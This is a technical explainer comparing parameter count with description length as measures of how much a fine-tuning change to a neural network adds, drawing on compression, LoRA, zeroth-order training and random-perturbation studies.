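# Description length versus parameter count of a behavioral change in neural networks

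## What do parameter count and description length measure?

A small update to a large neural network can change what the network does on almost any input. Parameter count and description length both measure the size of such an update. The parameter count is how many numbers someone trained or altered to make the change. The description length is the number of bits in the shortest message from which a receiver could reconstruct the result. The two measures often differ, sometimes by enormous factors. This difference bears on the practical question of whether a short period of training late in an AI model's development gives it anything new or mostly brings out what it had already learned.

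A neural network is a function made largely of matrices. A language model converts its input text into a list of vectors. Successive layers multiply these vectors by matrices and apply simple nonlinear functions, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The entries of the matrices are the network's weights, or parameters, and large models have billions of them. Every input goes through the same matrices, so it is not very surprising that changing a single entry can in principle shift the output on all inputs.

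Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The weights start random, and an optimizer adjusts them in many small steps so that the network gets better at predicting a large, general body of text. The models in Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, were pretrained on terabytes of data. In this report, "pretrained network" or "base" means the network as it was before the change under discussion, even if it had already had some further training.

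Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, on a smaller and more specific dataset or on a reward. In supervised fine-tuning, the network learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and a numerical reward determines which of them become more likely. The reward may come from a program that checks the answer, or from a reward model, a second network trained on human judgments of which answers are better. The simplest form of fine-tuning adjusts every weight.

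LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains far fewer numbers. It freezes a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns and adds a product of two matrices, W′ = W + AB, where A is d by r, B is r by k, and r is small. Training changes only A and B, which hold r(d + k) numbers. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 8, that is 65,536 trained numbers against 16.8 million in the frozen matrix. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, trained 2.1 million numbers this way on a model of 1.28 billion parameters, or 0.16%, and raised its accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 61% to 67%. But the entries of AB are generally all nonzero, so the update alters every weight in the matrices it applies to. A parameter count therefore needs to specify whether it counts the numbers trained or the weights altered.

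### Description length and the decoder

Description length comes from algorithmic information theory, where it is usually called Kolmogorov complexity. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) defines the complexity of a string x relative to a decoding program U, which turns bit strings into bit strings. The complexity is the length of the shortest message y for which U(y) = x. A million bits that repeat 01 have a very short description, because the message only has to contain the pattern and the count. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the tosses themselves. The definition also applies to a file of network weights, which is a string of bits.

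The conditional version lets the receiver hold something in advance. Shen's illustration is a friend who already has a string similar to the one on its way, so that a shorter message will do. In the formal definition that *On Empirical Entropy* (2011) uses, K(x | y) is the length of the shortest input on which a fixed universal machine, with y as auxiliary information, outputs x. For a change to a network, y is the base and x is the network after the change:

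K(new network | base) = the length of the shortest message that turns the base into the new network.

The base weights are only one part of what the receiver uses. The decoder is everything that turns the message into the changed network: base weights, code, training algorithm and random number generator. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, describe a protocol that shows how much work a decoder can do. Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have the result. Sending the new weights could take billions of bits. Bob, however, has the same starting weights, the same training algorithm with all its settings, and the training inputs without their labels. Alice sends the labels one at a time, each encoded using the current model's own predictions, so a label to which the model already gives high probability costs almost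 nothing. After each label, both of them run the same training step. Bob ends up with Alice's exact network, and all that passed between them was a compressed list of labels. (Anyone who quotes the length of that list as the size of the change has put the training inputs into the decoder, and should say so.)

Two people can thus assign different lengths to the same change because they assume different decoders. Their disagreement has a ceiling. If Bob lacks a decoder V, Alice can send him V itself as a program of v bits and put her message after it, which is how a self-extracting archive works. For a universal machine U this gives

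K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + v,

whatever x is. Changing the decoder therefore shifts the description length by at most a constant.

"Constant" here means that the number does not depend on x, though it can be large. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use a Python interpreter with all its libraries as their decoder and do not count its code. Their own scripts add between 2,080 and 8,376 bits. They concede that one could abuse this rule by hiding a whole program in a library. The base network can be hidden in a constant in the same way. Shen proves that for any fixed y, K(x) and K(x | y) differ by at most a constant that depends on y. When y is a large language model, that constant can run to gigabytes, and ignoring it would leave the information in the network uncounted.

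A description can also target either a network's exact weights or only its behavior. Most questions about behavior do not require reconstructing the weights exactly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead consider the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. Many different networks may reach that score, and it is enough to describe the one with the shortest description. The shortest description of a behavior is therefore at most as long as the description of any particular network that shows it, plus the few bits of code that run the network.

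No procedure computes these lengths in general. If one did, a short program could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and stop at the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. That program would describe the string in far fewer than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. One can still approximate the lengths from above by running every candidate message for a limited time, keeping the shortest one that produces the target, and repeating with more time. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) shows that this estimate eventually reaches the true value, but that no general test can determine when it has. At any stopping time, the estimate is still too high for infinitely many strings.

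Every measured description length is therefore an upper bound. The 2.1 million LoRA numbers above would take up about 4.2 megabytes at 16 bits each, so 4.2 megabytes (plus the code) are enough to describe that change. This doesn't tell us whether 4 kilobytes would also have been enough. An experiment can show that a change has a short description, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists, since a better search might have succeeded.

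### Two senses of a large change

When people call a behavioral change large, they may mean that the outputs differ greatly from what they were before, or that the new behavior is complex and would take a long message to specify from scratch. People easily confuse the two, but a model's outputs can change greatly even when the new behavior is very simple.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) contains an accidental demonstration. The researchers were training a language model to continue stories in a positive tone, using a reward learned from human ratings, when a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. The same bug reversed the sign of a penalty for drifting away from natural text, and the net effect was that the output stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so training now pushed the model toward such text,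 and soon it produced nothing else, regardless of how the story began. The researchers called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

A reversed sign takes about one bit to specify to someone who has the rest of the training setup, yet it changed almost every output. The new behavior was, if anything, simpler than the old, since it consisted of one kind of content whatever the prompt. The base model supplied the information about English and the learned reward supplied the information about what people find offensive, so the bit did not have to encode either. The one-bit figure is generous because it assumes the receiver has both models. A receiver with the base model but without the reward model would need a longer message that included the human ratings or some substitute for them.

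Training on data can produce a similar reversal. According to *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), fine-tuning a reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain inverted its preferences in seven other domains. The starting model already represented sound and harmful answers differently. Narrow fine-tuning of any kind shrank that separation, and harmful data then moved the harmful answers to the side that the final layer scores as good. The effect on the network was close to a sign flip, although a thousand text pairs require a much longer description than a minus sign.

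Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single weight can destroy a model's ability to generate text. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose a thousandfold. In Llama-7B, the weight is at row 3968, column 7003 of one matrix in layer 2, according to Apple's summary of the work, *the super weight*. Specifying one weight out of seven billion takes 33 bits, and the instruction to set it to zero takes a few more. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights did little harm. The critical weight produces a very large activation that persists through the later layers and lowers the probability of stopwords, common words that carry little content. Without it, stopwords become much more likely and the text becomes incoherent. Removing the weight changes the model's outputs drastically, but the new behavior is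 very simple.

The finding holds for some models but perhaps not all. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the weights that Yu and colleagues had located in five models, performance collapsed, as measured by perplexity. In five other models, they removed weights chosen by size alone and found no measurable effect, which may only mean that size is a poor guide to which weights are critical. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports small sets of critical neurons (single entries in the output of a component) across 21 models. In one 70-billion-parameter model, the probability of "Paris" as the capital of France was 0.74 with one such neuron switched off, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with three.

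Weights that can wreck a model when changed are not necessarily good ones to train. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the top-ranked weights, in sets of 100 to 8,192, accuracy on four-choice questions fell to about 25%, which is chance level. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised it from 61% to 64%. Many different networks produce nonsense, so a change that breaks a model can have a short description. Far fewer networks have a given useful change, so a short description of one needs more explanation.

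### 208 bits and 15 gigabytes

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a language model's score on grade-school math problems from 76% to 91% by training 13 numbers. Each number takes 16 bits, so the trained part of the change takes 208 bits, or 26 bytes. The network has 7,615,487,488 parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up about 122 billion bits, or 15.2 gigabytes, about 586 million times as much as the trained part. Compression would not close much of that gap, since zip reduced the size of the weights by only about a fifth when Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried it on three models.

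The 208-bit message depends on a particular decoder. It encodes 13 trained parameters, which a formula spreads over whole weight matrices by combining fixed random matrices with directions computed from the base model's weights. The receiver needs code for that formula, and either the random matrices or the seed that regenerates them. Even the shortest script that Vergara-Browne and colleagues counted in their own experiments is ten times as long as this message. But a few kilobytes of code account for very little of the 15 gigabytes.

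Twenty-six bytes hold 26 characters of plain English text, too few to explain how to read a word problem, let alone solve one. Most of what the changed network does with such problems must therefore come from the decoder. The most obvious source is the base network, which had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions and solved 76% of the problems before the change. Morris and colleagues theorize that the knowledge was already in the weights and only the style of the answers had to change. Another possible source is the computation done during training, which can produce structure that is not encoded in any message.

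These possibilities suggest two provisional definitions. Selection is a change that makes the network use a behavior or ability it already contains. The message is then a pointer to one of the items the decoder can already produce. Construction is a change that yields structure the network lacked. The message may contain that structure as payload, meaning content that the base does not supply, or the structure may arise from computation during training. Donoway and colleagues draw a similar line between eliciting a capability and teaching one.

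The definitions are provisional because of the word "contains". A network may have an ability that no ordinary prompt brings out, and Donoway and colleagues point out that this latent ability can look the same as an absent one if we compare only demonstrated behavior. Two models can start from the same poor score and reach the same good one, even though one selected an ability it already had and the other constructed a new one.

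## Why can few changed parameters carry many bits, and many changed parameters few?

Whether a change could have given a network something new depends partly on how much information the change can carry, and the number of changed parameters is a poor measure of that. A single parameter can store a whole dataset if it has enough digits, while a few dozen bits can specify an update that alters every weight in the network.

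### A dataset inside one number

Piantadosi's *One parameter is always enough* (2018) constructs an equation with one adjustable parameter that can fit any finite scatterplot to any chosen accuracy. Boué's *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) builds the same kind of equation from a simpler scheme that makes it easy to see where the data is stored.

Scale all the data values to lie between 0 and 1, and write each one in binary with the same number of digits, τ. Join the digits into one long string and read it as a single binary fraction, α. To get the values back, double α, drop the whole-number part, and repeat. Each doubling moves the digits one place to the left and discards the leading one. After kτ doublings, the digits of value number k (counting from zero) come first:

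x_k ≈ 2^(kτ) α mod 1, with an error below 1/2^τ.

For example, the values 0.75, 0.3125 and 0.5625 have the four-digit binary expansions 0.1100, 0.0101 and 0.1001. Joining the digits after the point gives α = 0.110001011001, or 0.771728515625 in decimal, which is within 1/16 of the first value. Doubling α four times multiplies it by 16 and gives 12.34765625. Dropping the 12 leaves 0.34765625, which is within 1/16 of the second value. Doubling that four times gives 5.5625, and dropping the 5 leaves exactly the third value.

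Dropping the whole-number part makes this function jump. Boué removes the jumps with a change of variable and arrives at

f_α(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) arcsin √α),

where x is the position of a value in the dataset. This looks like an ordinary smooth model with one parameter. Boué found values of α for which it draws animals, produces small color images, or plays a recording of a man saying "Hello world". Mother Jones' *How to Draw an Elephant Using Trigonometry* (2018) reproduces an elephant that Piantadosi fitted in the same spirit.

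The bits are in the digits of α. A thousand values at 8 bits each need 8,000 bits, or about 2,400 decimal digits, so Boué had to use special software for very long numbers. No fixed equation can avoid this in general, because a parameter of n bits can take only 2^n values and so can produce at most 2^n datasets. There are 2^8000 possible datasets of a thousand 8-bit values, and most of them need a parameter of nearly 8,000 bits.

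In the terms of the previous section, α is all payload. The equation specifies how to read the digits of α and contains no information about animals or voices. Boué also encoded 95 daily values of the S&P 500 index in 760 bits, and the equation reproduced those values. From day 96 on, its output was random because the encoded digits had run out.

A real-valued parameter therefore has no definite length in bits until someone decides how precisely to write it down. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, give a rule for this. Sender and receiver agree on a grid of candidate models, and the code for a candidate has length

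log₂(volume of the whole parameter space / volume of the region that predicts about equally well).

A parameter takes more bits to describe when small errors in it matter. If 1/1,024 of the space is good enough, 10 bits are enough to specify that region. In Boué's simpler scheme, α has to lie in an interval about 2^−8000 wide, which again takes about 8,000 bits.

A weight stored in 16 bits can take at most 65,536 values, so n trained numbers at that precision carry at most 16n bits. This is why the 13-parameter result of Morris and colleagues has a short message, given its decoder. The bound assumes that someone fixed the decoder before looking at the results. A researcher who tries a million random seeds and keeps the best adds up to 20 bits through the choice of seed. If the researcher can choose which weights to alter, their positions carry information too. With those choices counted,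 a change described by a few trained numbers at ordinary precision has a short message, but a change that alters many weights can have a short message too.

### Every weight changed, few bits sent

Multiplying every weight by 1.01 changes all the nonzero weights, but describing the change takes only one number and an instruction. If only the last matrix of a language model, which computes a score for each possible next token, is multiplied by 1.01, the ranking of the tokens stays the same and the model becomes slightly more confident in its top choices.

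Adding noise looks much less orderly. A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short seed into a long sequence of numbers that look random. *ElasticZO* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a seed of 4 bytes regenerates a noise vector as large as the model. If z(s) is the noise from seed s and σ is its strength, the changed weights are

θ′ = θ + σ z(s).

The seed takes 32 bits and σ another 16, so the noise has a 48-bit description whatever the size of the network. A file compressor without access to the generator would find almost no pattern in this noise, and its output for a large model would run to gigabytes. Noise from real coin tosses would almost certainly need a description that long, so compressed size would not distinguish the two.

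Of course, 48 bits can reach at most 2^48 different updates, a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Whether a single seed can point to a useful update is a separate question, but a weighted series of them certainly can amount to one. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, fine-tuned models with a method called MeZO that repeats four operations:

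1. Generate a noise vector z from a seed.
2. Measure the model's error on a few training examples twice, with the weights shifted by +εz and then by −εz, where ε is a small number.
3. Divide the difference between the two errors by 2ε. The result, g, is a single number that measures how steeply the error rises in the direction z.
4. Subtract ηgz from the weights, where η is the step size.

After T steps, the weights are

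θ_T = θ_0 − η_1 g_1 z_1 − η_2 g_2 z_2 − … − η_T g_T z_T.

Every step changes every weight, but g is the only part of the update that a receiver can't regenerate. One master seed produces all the noise vectors, and the step sizes follow a schedule fixed in advance. The receiver doesn't need the training examples because they affect the updates only through the values of g.

Malladi and colleagues record 20,000 steps of MeZO training on a 66-billion-parameter model by storing each step's g in 2 bytes, which takes about 40 kilobytes in total. A LoRA adapter for the same model has 19 million trained numbers and takes 38 megabytes. MeZO trained about 3,500 times as many parameters as LoRA, but its record is about 950 times shorter.

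The method also works reasonably well. On a 13-billion-parameter model, again with 20,000 steps, it raised accuracy at classifying sentence sentiment from 58.8% to 91.4%. Its score on a reading comprehension test rose from 46.2 to 84.7, compared with 84.9 for conventional fine-tuning of all weights. It did worse than conventional fine-tuning on some other tasks, scoring 67.9 against 83.9 on one test of textual inference. It worked only when a prompt put the task into a form close to ordinary text, so the receiver also needs that prompt to use the result.

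Later methods keep the same structure at larger scale. Evolution strategies try many noise vectors at each step and combine them, weighting each according to its reward. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports strong results from searching over billions of parameters this way. *DART-ES* (2026) describes a version in which several machines regenerate noise from seeds and measure rewards, and the main copy of the model regenerates the same noise to build the update. A log of the seeds and rewards would be enough to rebuild the final weights, given the base model and the settings.

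Another approach is to train only d numbers and use a fixed random map to turn them into changes to all P of the network's weights. If the map were an arbitrary table of numbers, the receiver would need all d × P entries, far more than the network contains. Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, regenerate the map from seeds, so a saved model contains only the d trained numbers and the seeds. However large P is, the weights can move in at most d independent directions from any point. Even a small d can be enough for a useful change. Urdshals and colleagues cite an earlier result in which training 200 numbers was enough for a language model with 335 million parameters to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

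### Rank-one updates

A rank-one update has the same property without randomness. It multiplies a column vector u with d entries by a row vector v with k entries and adds the result to a weight matrix. The update's entry in row i and column j is u_i v_j, so all d × k weights change if neither vector contains a zero.

With u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 5, 7), the rows of the update are (3, 5, 7) and (6, 10, 14). The second row has to be a multiple of the first. Anyone who knows the first row and the first column can therefore fill in everything else:

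entry (i, j) = entry (i, 1) × entry (1, j) / entry (1, 1),

as long as the corner entry is not zero. The first row has k entries, the first column has d, and they share the corner, which leaves d + k − 1 free numbers. The vectors themselves have d + k entries, but doubling u and halving v gives the same update, so one of those numbers is redundant.

A rank-one update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,191 free numbers but can alter all 16.8 million weights. In general, a rank-r update to a d by k matrix has r(d + k − r) free numbers. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 on the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix trains 65,536 numbers, but only 65,472 of them are free.

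Such an update changes the matrix's output for an input vector x by u times (v · x). The change always points along u, and its size depends on how well x matches v. The update has little effect on inputs that barely match v, which makes it suitable for editing a single fact.

The number of bits needed to describe a change depends on how its free numbers are encoded as well as how many there are. At 16 bits each, 8,191 numbers take about 16 kilobytes. They would take about 1 kilobyte if one bit each were enough, and 4 bytes if a known generator could produce them all from a 4-byte seed.

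### One bit per weight

Ordinary fine-tuning produces a difference matrix, Δ = W_fine − W_base, with a separate value for each weight, rather than a list of seeds or a low-rank product. The number of bits needed to describe Δ depends on how accurately the receiver has to reproduce it.

Reproducing a fine-tuned model's weights exactly can take many bits. *ULPack* (2026) losslessly compresses the difference between GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and a fine-tuned version of it. This reduces the size only from 343 to 227 megabytes, or about 21 bits for each 32-bit weight. Much of this probably records low-order digits that hardly affect what the model does.

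*BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) discards those digits. It keeps only the sign of each entry of Δ and one scale per matrix, initially the average size of the matrix's entries. It then adjusts the scales so that the compressed model's outputs match those of the fine-tuned one. The message takes slightly more than one bit per weight. On grade-school math problems, the base version of Llama 2-7B scored 13.6%, the fine-tuned chat version 22.7%, and the compressed chat version 20.2%. On a test of conversation, compression lowered the score less, from 6.56 to 6.47.

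They also tried replacing Δ with a low-rank matrix, but at rank 128 the math score was 11.8%, lower than the base model's. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-128 approximation at 16 bits per number takes 128 × 8,192 × 16 bits, or 16.8 million, exactly as many as one bit per entry. So two descriptions of the same matrices, equal in length, gave quite different results. Full fine-tuning had spread the difference over many directions, and the signs captured that better than a few directions in high precision did.

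One bit per weight is not always enough. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *D-QRELO*, found that existing compression methods fail on models fine-tuned on large datasets. More data made the entries of Δ larger and less predictable. Their method uses one bit per weight plus additional bits for a low-rank correction.

### Sending the data instead

Liu and colleagues took their result as a sign that fine-tuning adds little information. But one bit per weight is a great deal of information for a large model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that it comes to about 3 billion bits for a model with 3 billion parameters, whereas a whole fine-tuning dataset of math problems takes about 30 million. A receiver with the base model and the training code could take the dataset, run the training, and end up with the fine-tuned weights from a message a hundred times shorter. (They paired their smallest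 model with their largest dataset, so their other pairings would give a wider gap.)

This gives a bound that holds however many weights the training alters:

K(fine-tuned network | base) ≤ bits in the dataset + bits in the training code, settings and seed,

up to the usual constant. The bound does little for pretraining, where the data runs to terabytes and the finished weights to gigabytes, so the weights are the shorter message. For fine-tuning it is usually the other way round. The price is computation, since the receiver of a dataset has to repeat the training, while the receiver of a weight difference only has to add it.

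The dataset can be compressed further using the model. The protocol of Donoway and colleagues, in which Alice sends Bob only labels, does this by prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential"). Let θ_0 be the weights they both start with, and θ_i the weights after both have trained on the first i examples. Alice encodes the label y_i using the probabilities that θ_{i−1} assigns to the possible labels for the input x_i. Bob can decode it because he has the same weights and therefore the same probabilities.

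The total length of the message is

−log₂ p(y_1 | x_1, θ_0) − log₂ p(y_2 | x_2, θ_1) − … − log₂ p(y_n | x_n, θ_{n−1}).

Suppose each label is one of four answers. A model that hasn't learned anything yet gives the right answer a probability of 0.25, so encoding the label takes 2 bits. Once training has raised the probability to 0.5, it takes 1 bit, and at 0.9 it takes 0.15 bits. Fractions of a bit are possible with codes that handle many labels together. Alice has to encode each label before training on it, because Bob can't use an update that depends on a label he hasn't seen. The number of bits for each label is also the model's ordinary training loss on a new example, so adding up the losses logged during the first pass through the data gives the total. Further passes add nothing to it, since by then Bob has all the labels.

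A badly chosen learning rate increases the total because later labels still take many bits to encode, and a different order of examples changes it somewhat. Donoway and colleagues recommend using the same order, or averaging over several, when comparing runs. They also define a separate quantity, excess description length, because a long message doesn't mean that the model learned much. If the labels are coin tosses, each takes about one bit to encode, even at the end of training, and the model learns nothing it can use on new inputs.

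Leaving out the inputs greatly reduces the total. For a thousand multiple-choice questions of 500 characters each, the labels take at most 2,000 bits if the model starts with equal probabilities and improves steadily, while the questions take 4 million bits as plain text. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do count the inputs. Their data-based programs contain the full training text, with each batch compressed using the model as it is at that point in training. The programs decompress each batch just before training on it.

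The same paper also writes adaptations as two other kinds of program. One contains the trained parameters of an adapter. The other contains a compressed prompt, with examples of the task and sometimes an explanation, and puts it before every question. The prompt changes no weights, so its parameter count is zero, but it still takes bits to describe. In the paper's experiments, prompts generally gave the best results among the shortest programs, training data among medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest. The resulting systems are equivalent only in their score on the task, and may well behave differently on everything else.

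Anyone who calls a change small should therefore state the precision, the decoder and the format. In the 66-billion-parameter example, the complete claim is that 40 kilobytes, written as 20,000 two-byte numbers, are enough to rebuild the fine-tuned weights up to rounding if the receiver has the base model, the noise generator and the step sizes. That figure is comparable with the size of another change only if the precision and the decoder are the same for both. The format can differ. Each format gives an upper bound on the description length, so it is worth trying several and keeping the shortest description.

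## How can a few bits pick out a complex behavior?

A short message can pick out a complex behavior if the receiver can already produce that behavior and only needs to know which one to produce. The length of the message then depends on the number of alternatives, not on the complexity of the chosen one. This index argument is correct, but it assumes that the desired behavior is among the alternatives, and for a neural network only experiments can establish this.

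### Counting messages

A message of b bits can take 2^b forms, and each form leads to one outcome, since any randomness in the decoder comes from a seed it shares with the encoder. Morris and colleagues trained 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits, so those numbers can produce at most 2^208 different networks, or about 4 × 10^62.

The decoder fixes the set of possible outcomes before anyone sends a message, so specifying one of N outcomes takes only log₂ N bits, rounded up. For example, ten bits are enough to specify any one of 1,024 programs on the receiver's disk. A chess engine may be a million times longer than a program that prints a zero, but ten bits can specify either one because the code for both is already on the disk.

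Items can also have codes of different lengths. As with the labels in prequential coding, an item that the sender wants with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so rarely wanted items take more than log₂ N bits.

Often more than one item will do. Suppose a fraction δ of all candidates behave acceptably. The sender and receiver generate the same random list of candidates from a shared seed. The sender tests them in order and transmits the position of the first acceptable one. On average that position is 1/δ, so the message takes about

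log₂(1/δ) bits,

plus a few to mark where the number ends. If one candidate in 1,000 is acceptable, this comes to about 10 bits. The sender may be unlucky, but the chance that none of the first n candidates is acceptable is (1 − δ)^n. With δ = 1/1,000 and n = 7,000, that is about 0.1%. A position in a list of 7,000 takes 12.8 bits, so near certainty adds fewer than three bits.

The sender must use computation to find the short message. Each extra bit in the index doubles the number of candidates to test, so a 10-bit index takes about a thousand tests to find and a 40-bit index about a trillion.

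The value of δ depends on where the candidates come from. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated it for networks with random weights, before any pretraining. They put the chance that such a network would closely match the predictions of Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, at about one in 10^360,000,000. An index into a list of random networks would therefore take about 1.2 billion bits, while the weights themselves take only about 500 million at 16 bits each. The 1.2 billion is probably too high, because the method tends to underestimate the share of acceptable networks. For the index to be short, the candidates have to come from a source where acceptable networks are much more common than at random initialization.

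### Whether the behavior is on the menu

Any list of manageable size leaves out most conceivable behaviors. There are 2^1000 ways to answer a thousand yes-or-no questions, but a 13-bit index can select from at most 8,192 of them, which may or may not include the set of correct answers. The size of the list determines how many bits are needed to pick out a behavior on it, but not whether a particular behavior is on it.

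A message can have room for a very long description and still fail to produce a simple behavior. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows this with shift adapters, which leave the weights alone and add a vector to the output of each layer, the same for every input. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a shift adapter has about 40,000 trained numbers, which could carry more than 600,000 bits at 16 bits each.

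The task was to read a list of up to 12 made-up words and give one of three answers according to a hidden rule. In one version, an arbitrary table matched the first letter to an answer. The adapter learned this rule and applied it without error to lists of new words. In another version, the answer was the remainder when the number of vowels was divided by three. After 10,000 training examples, the adapter got 36% right, compared with 33% by chance.

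The vowel rule fits in one sentence of English, so its complexity doesn't explain the failure. Before any adapter training, the researchers had tried to predict the answers from a weighted sum of the base model's internal activations. This worked perfectly for the first-letter rule and at about chance level for the vowel rule. Across 24 combinations of rule and model, no shift adapter learned a rule that this simple readout could not recover. A LoRA adapter of rank 64, which can change how the network processes each input, reached 52% on the vowel rule. With constant shifts as the only permitted change, the base model offered nothing for the message to point to. (Even for the first-letter rule, the table itself had to come from the training data. It is a payload of at most 41 bits for 26 letters.)

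### What a single label can contribute

Training examples can also serve as an index that selects which of several possible tasks a learner performs. Donoway and colleagues describe a toy model of this called hypothesis collapse, in which a learner considers N rules equally likely and then sees one labeled example that only one of the rules fits. Its uncertainty about the rule falls from log₂ N bits to zero. They conclude that a single label can provide log₂ N bits about the rule, even a yes-or-no label with at most one bit of entropy. If labels regularly did this, a small dataset could select among far more behaviors than the number of possible messages allows.

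A yes-or-no label can remove more than one bit of uncertainty only if the learner thought it improbable, and encoding it then also takes more than one bit. If a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and one rule answers "yes" to a question while the other 1,023 answer "no", the learner gives "yes" a probability of 1/1,024. Encoding a "yes" with the learner's predictions therefore takes −log₂(1/1,024) = 10 bits, as many as it removes by leaving only one rule. A "no" eliminates one rule and takes 0.0014 bits. On average, the label takes 0.011 bits to encode and removes the same amount of uncertainty.

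Suppose a learner starts with a set of equally likely rules, each of which gives a definite answer for every input. If a label is consistent with a fraction q of the rules, the learner had given it probability q, so encoding the label takes log₂(1/q) bits and learning it removes the same number of bits of uncertainty about the rule. A yes-or-no label can occasionally provide ten bits of information, but it provides at most one bit on average, when the rules split evenly. Identifying one of 1,024 equally likely rules therefore takes at least ten such labels on average.

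The paper's formal proposition has a related problem. According to the proposition, one example adds log₂ of the number of possible labels to the description length, while the learner gains log₂ N. This requires that exactly one rule fits the observed label and that every possible label fits the same number of rules. Both conditions can hold only if there are as many labels as rules, and then the two quantities are equal. The paper also gives a more general bound, that one example contributes at most the smaller of the two. The ten-bit "yes" exceeds this limit, so the bound holds for averages but not for every example.

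A teacher who chooses the question can convey more than one bit with a single labeled example. Suppose each of the 1,024 rules has a question whose answer is "yes" only under that rule, and the teacher always picks the question for the correct rule. The learner can then predict that the label will be "yes", so all ten bits come from the choice of question. In the protocol with Alice and Bob, Bob already has the questions, so counting only the label bits would miss these ten.

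A few examples can still greatly improve later performance. Each of the 1,024 rules may determine the answers to a million further questions, and a learner that has identified the right rule will answer all of them correctly. But the learner's uncertainty about those answers was never more than ten bits, because it only needed to learn which rule applied. Donoway and colleagues give the example of the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" could each be the right response, depending on the task. If the three are equally likely, a model that can already add needs only 1.6 bits to pick the right one, and one example supplies them.

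### Random neighbors of a pretrained network

The previous section left open whether a single random seed can point to a useful update. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this directly. They added noise σz from a seed to the weights θ of a pretrained model, in the way described there, and measured how well the result performed. There was no gradient and no second step. They define the solution density as the probability that such a perturbation raises the score by at least a margin m:

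δ(m) = P[score(θ + σz) ≥ score(θ) + m].

This is the δ of the index argument, with perturbed networks as the candidates.

The density increased with model size across several Qwen2.5 models, each tested with 500 perturbations. Practically none of the perturbed networks with half a billion parameters matched or beat the original on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, but 64% of those with 32 billion did. On Countdown, where the task is to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%. A perturbation with no effect would also match the original, but the density still grew with size when the requirement was an improvement of five percentage points.

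Networks without pretraining scored close to zero whatever their size, even with the best perturbations. A smaller experiment helps explain why: the variety of the pretraining data determined what random perturbations could bring out. Gan and Isola gave a small network the beginning of a straight line to continue and tried 1,000 perturbations. When the network had no pretraining, none of them continued the line well. When it had been pretrained on a mixture of lines, sine waves, square waves and other shapes, the perturbed networks continued the line in many different ways, each resembling some kind of curve from the training data, and the best few followed the line. When it had been pretrained only on straight lines, the original network was already nearly perfect and perturbing it didn't help.

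RandOpt perturbs the network using 5,000 different seeds, scores each perturbed network on 200 training problems, and keeps the best 50. All 50 then answer each new problem, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. This raised the GSM8K score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 58.8% to 76.4%. A standard reinforcement learning method reached 72.1%, but it used only one answer per problem.

Describing the result takes very few bits. If the sender and receiver have the same numbered list of 5,000 seeds, identifying one seed takes log₂ 5,000 ≈ 12.3 bits. The order of the 50 selected seeds doesn't affect the vote, so there are 5,000! / (50! × 4,950!) possible selections, and identifying one takes about 400 bits, or 50 bytes. The noise strength σ needs no extra bits because a seed's position in the list determines it. The receiver also needs the base model, the noise generator and the code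 for voting.

The training problems affect the final system only through the choice of seeds, so the method can have learned at most 400 bits from them. That is too little to store even the answers to the 200 problems, which would take about 1,300 bits if they were arbitrary numbers from 1 to 100. The ability to solve new problems must therefore come almost entirely from the decoder.

The 50 voting networks are not a single changed network, but Gan and Isola also trained one model to imitate the networks' responses to 500 problems, and it scored 74.9%. A receiver with the seeds could regenerate those responses and repeat the training. The description of that single network would be the 400 bits plus the 500 problems with their answers and the training settings.

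A single seed achieves less. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, quote a GSM8K score of 67.9% for RandOpt with only its best seed, about half of the full gain. In their own runs on the same model, they chose the best of 1,000 seeds, which takes 10 bits to specify. The chosen networks scored 66.1% on GSM8K, compared with 61.5% for the original, and 39.8% on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems, compared with 41.0% for the original. On the 200 problems used for selection, they had gained 7.3 and 5.3 points, so part of that gain was good luck on those problems.

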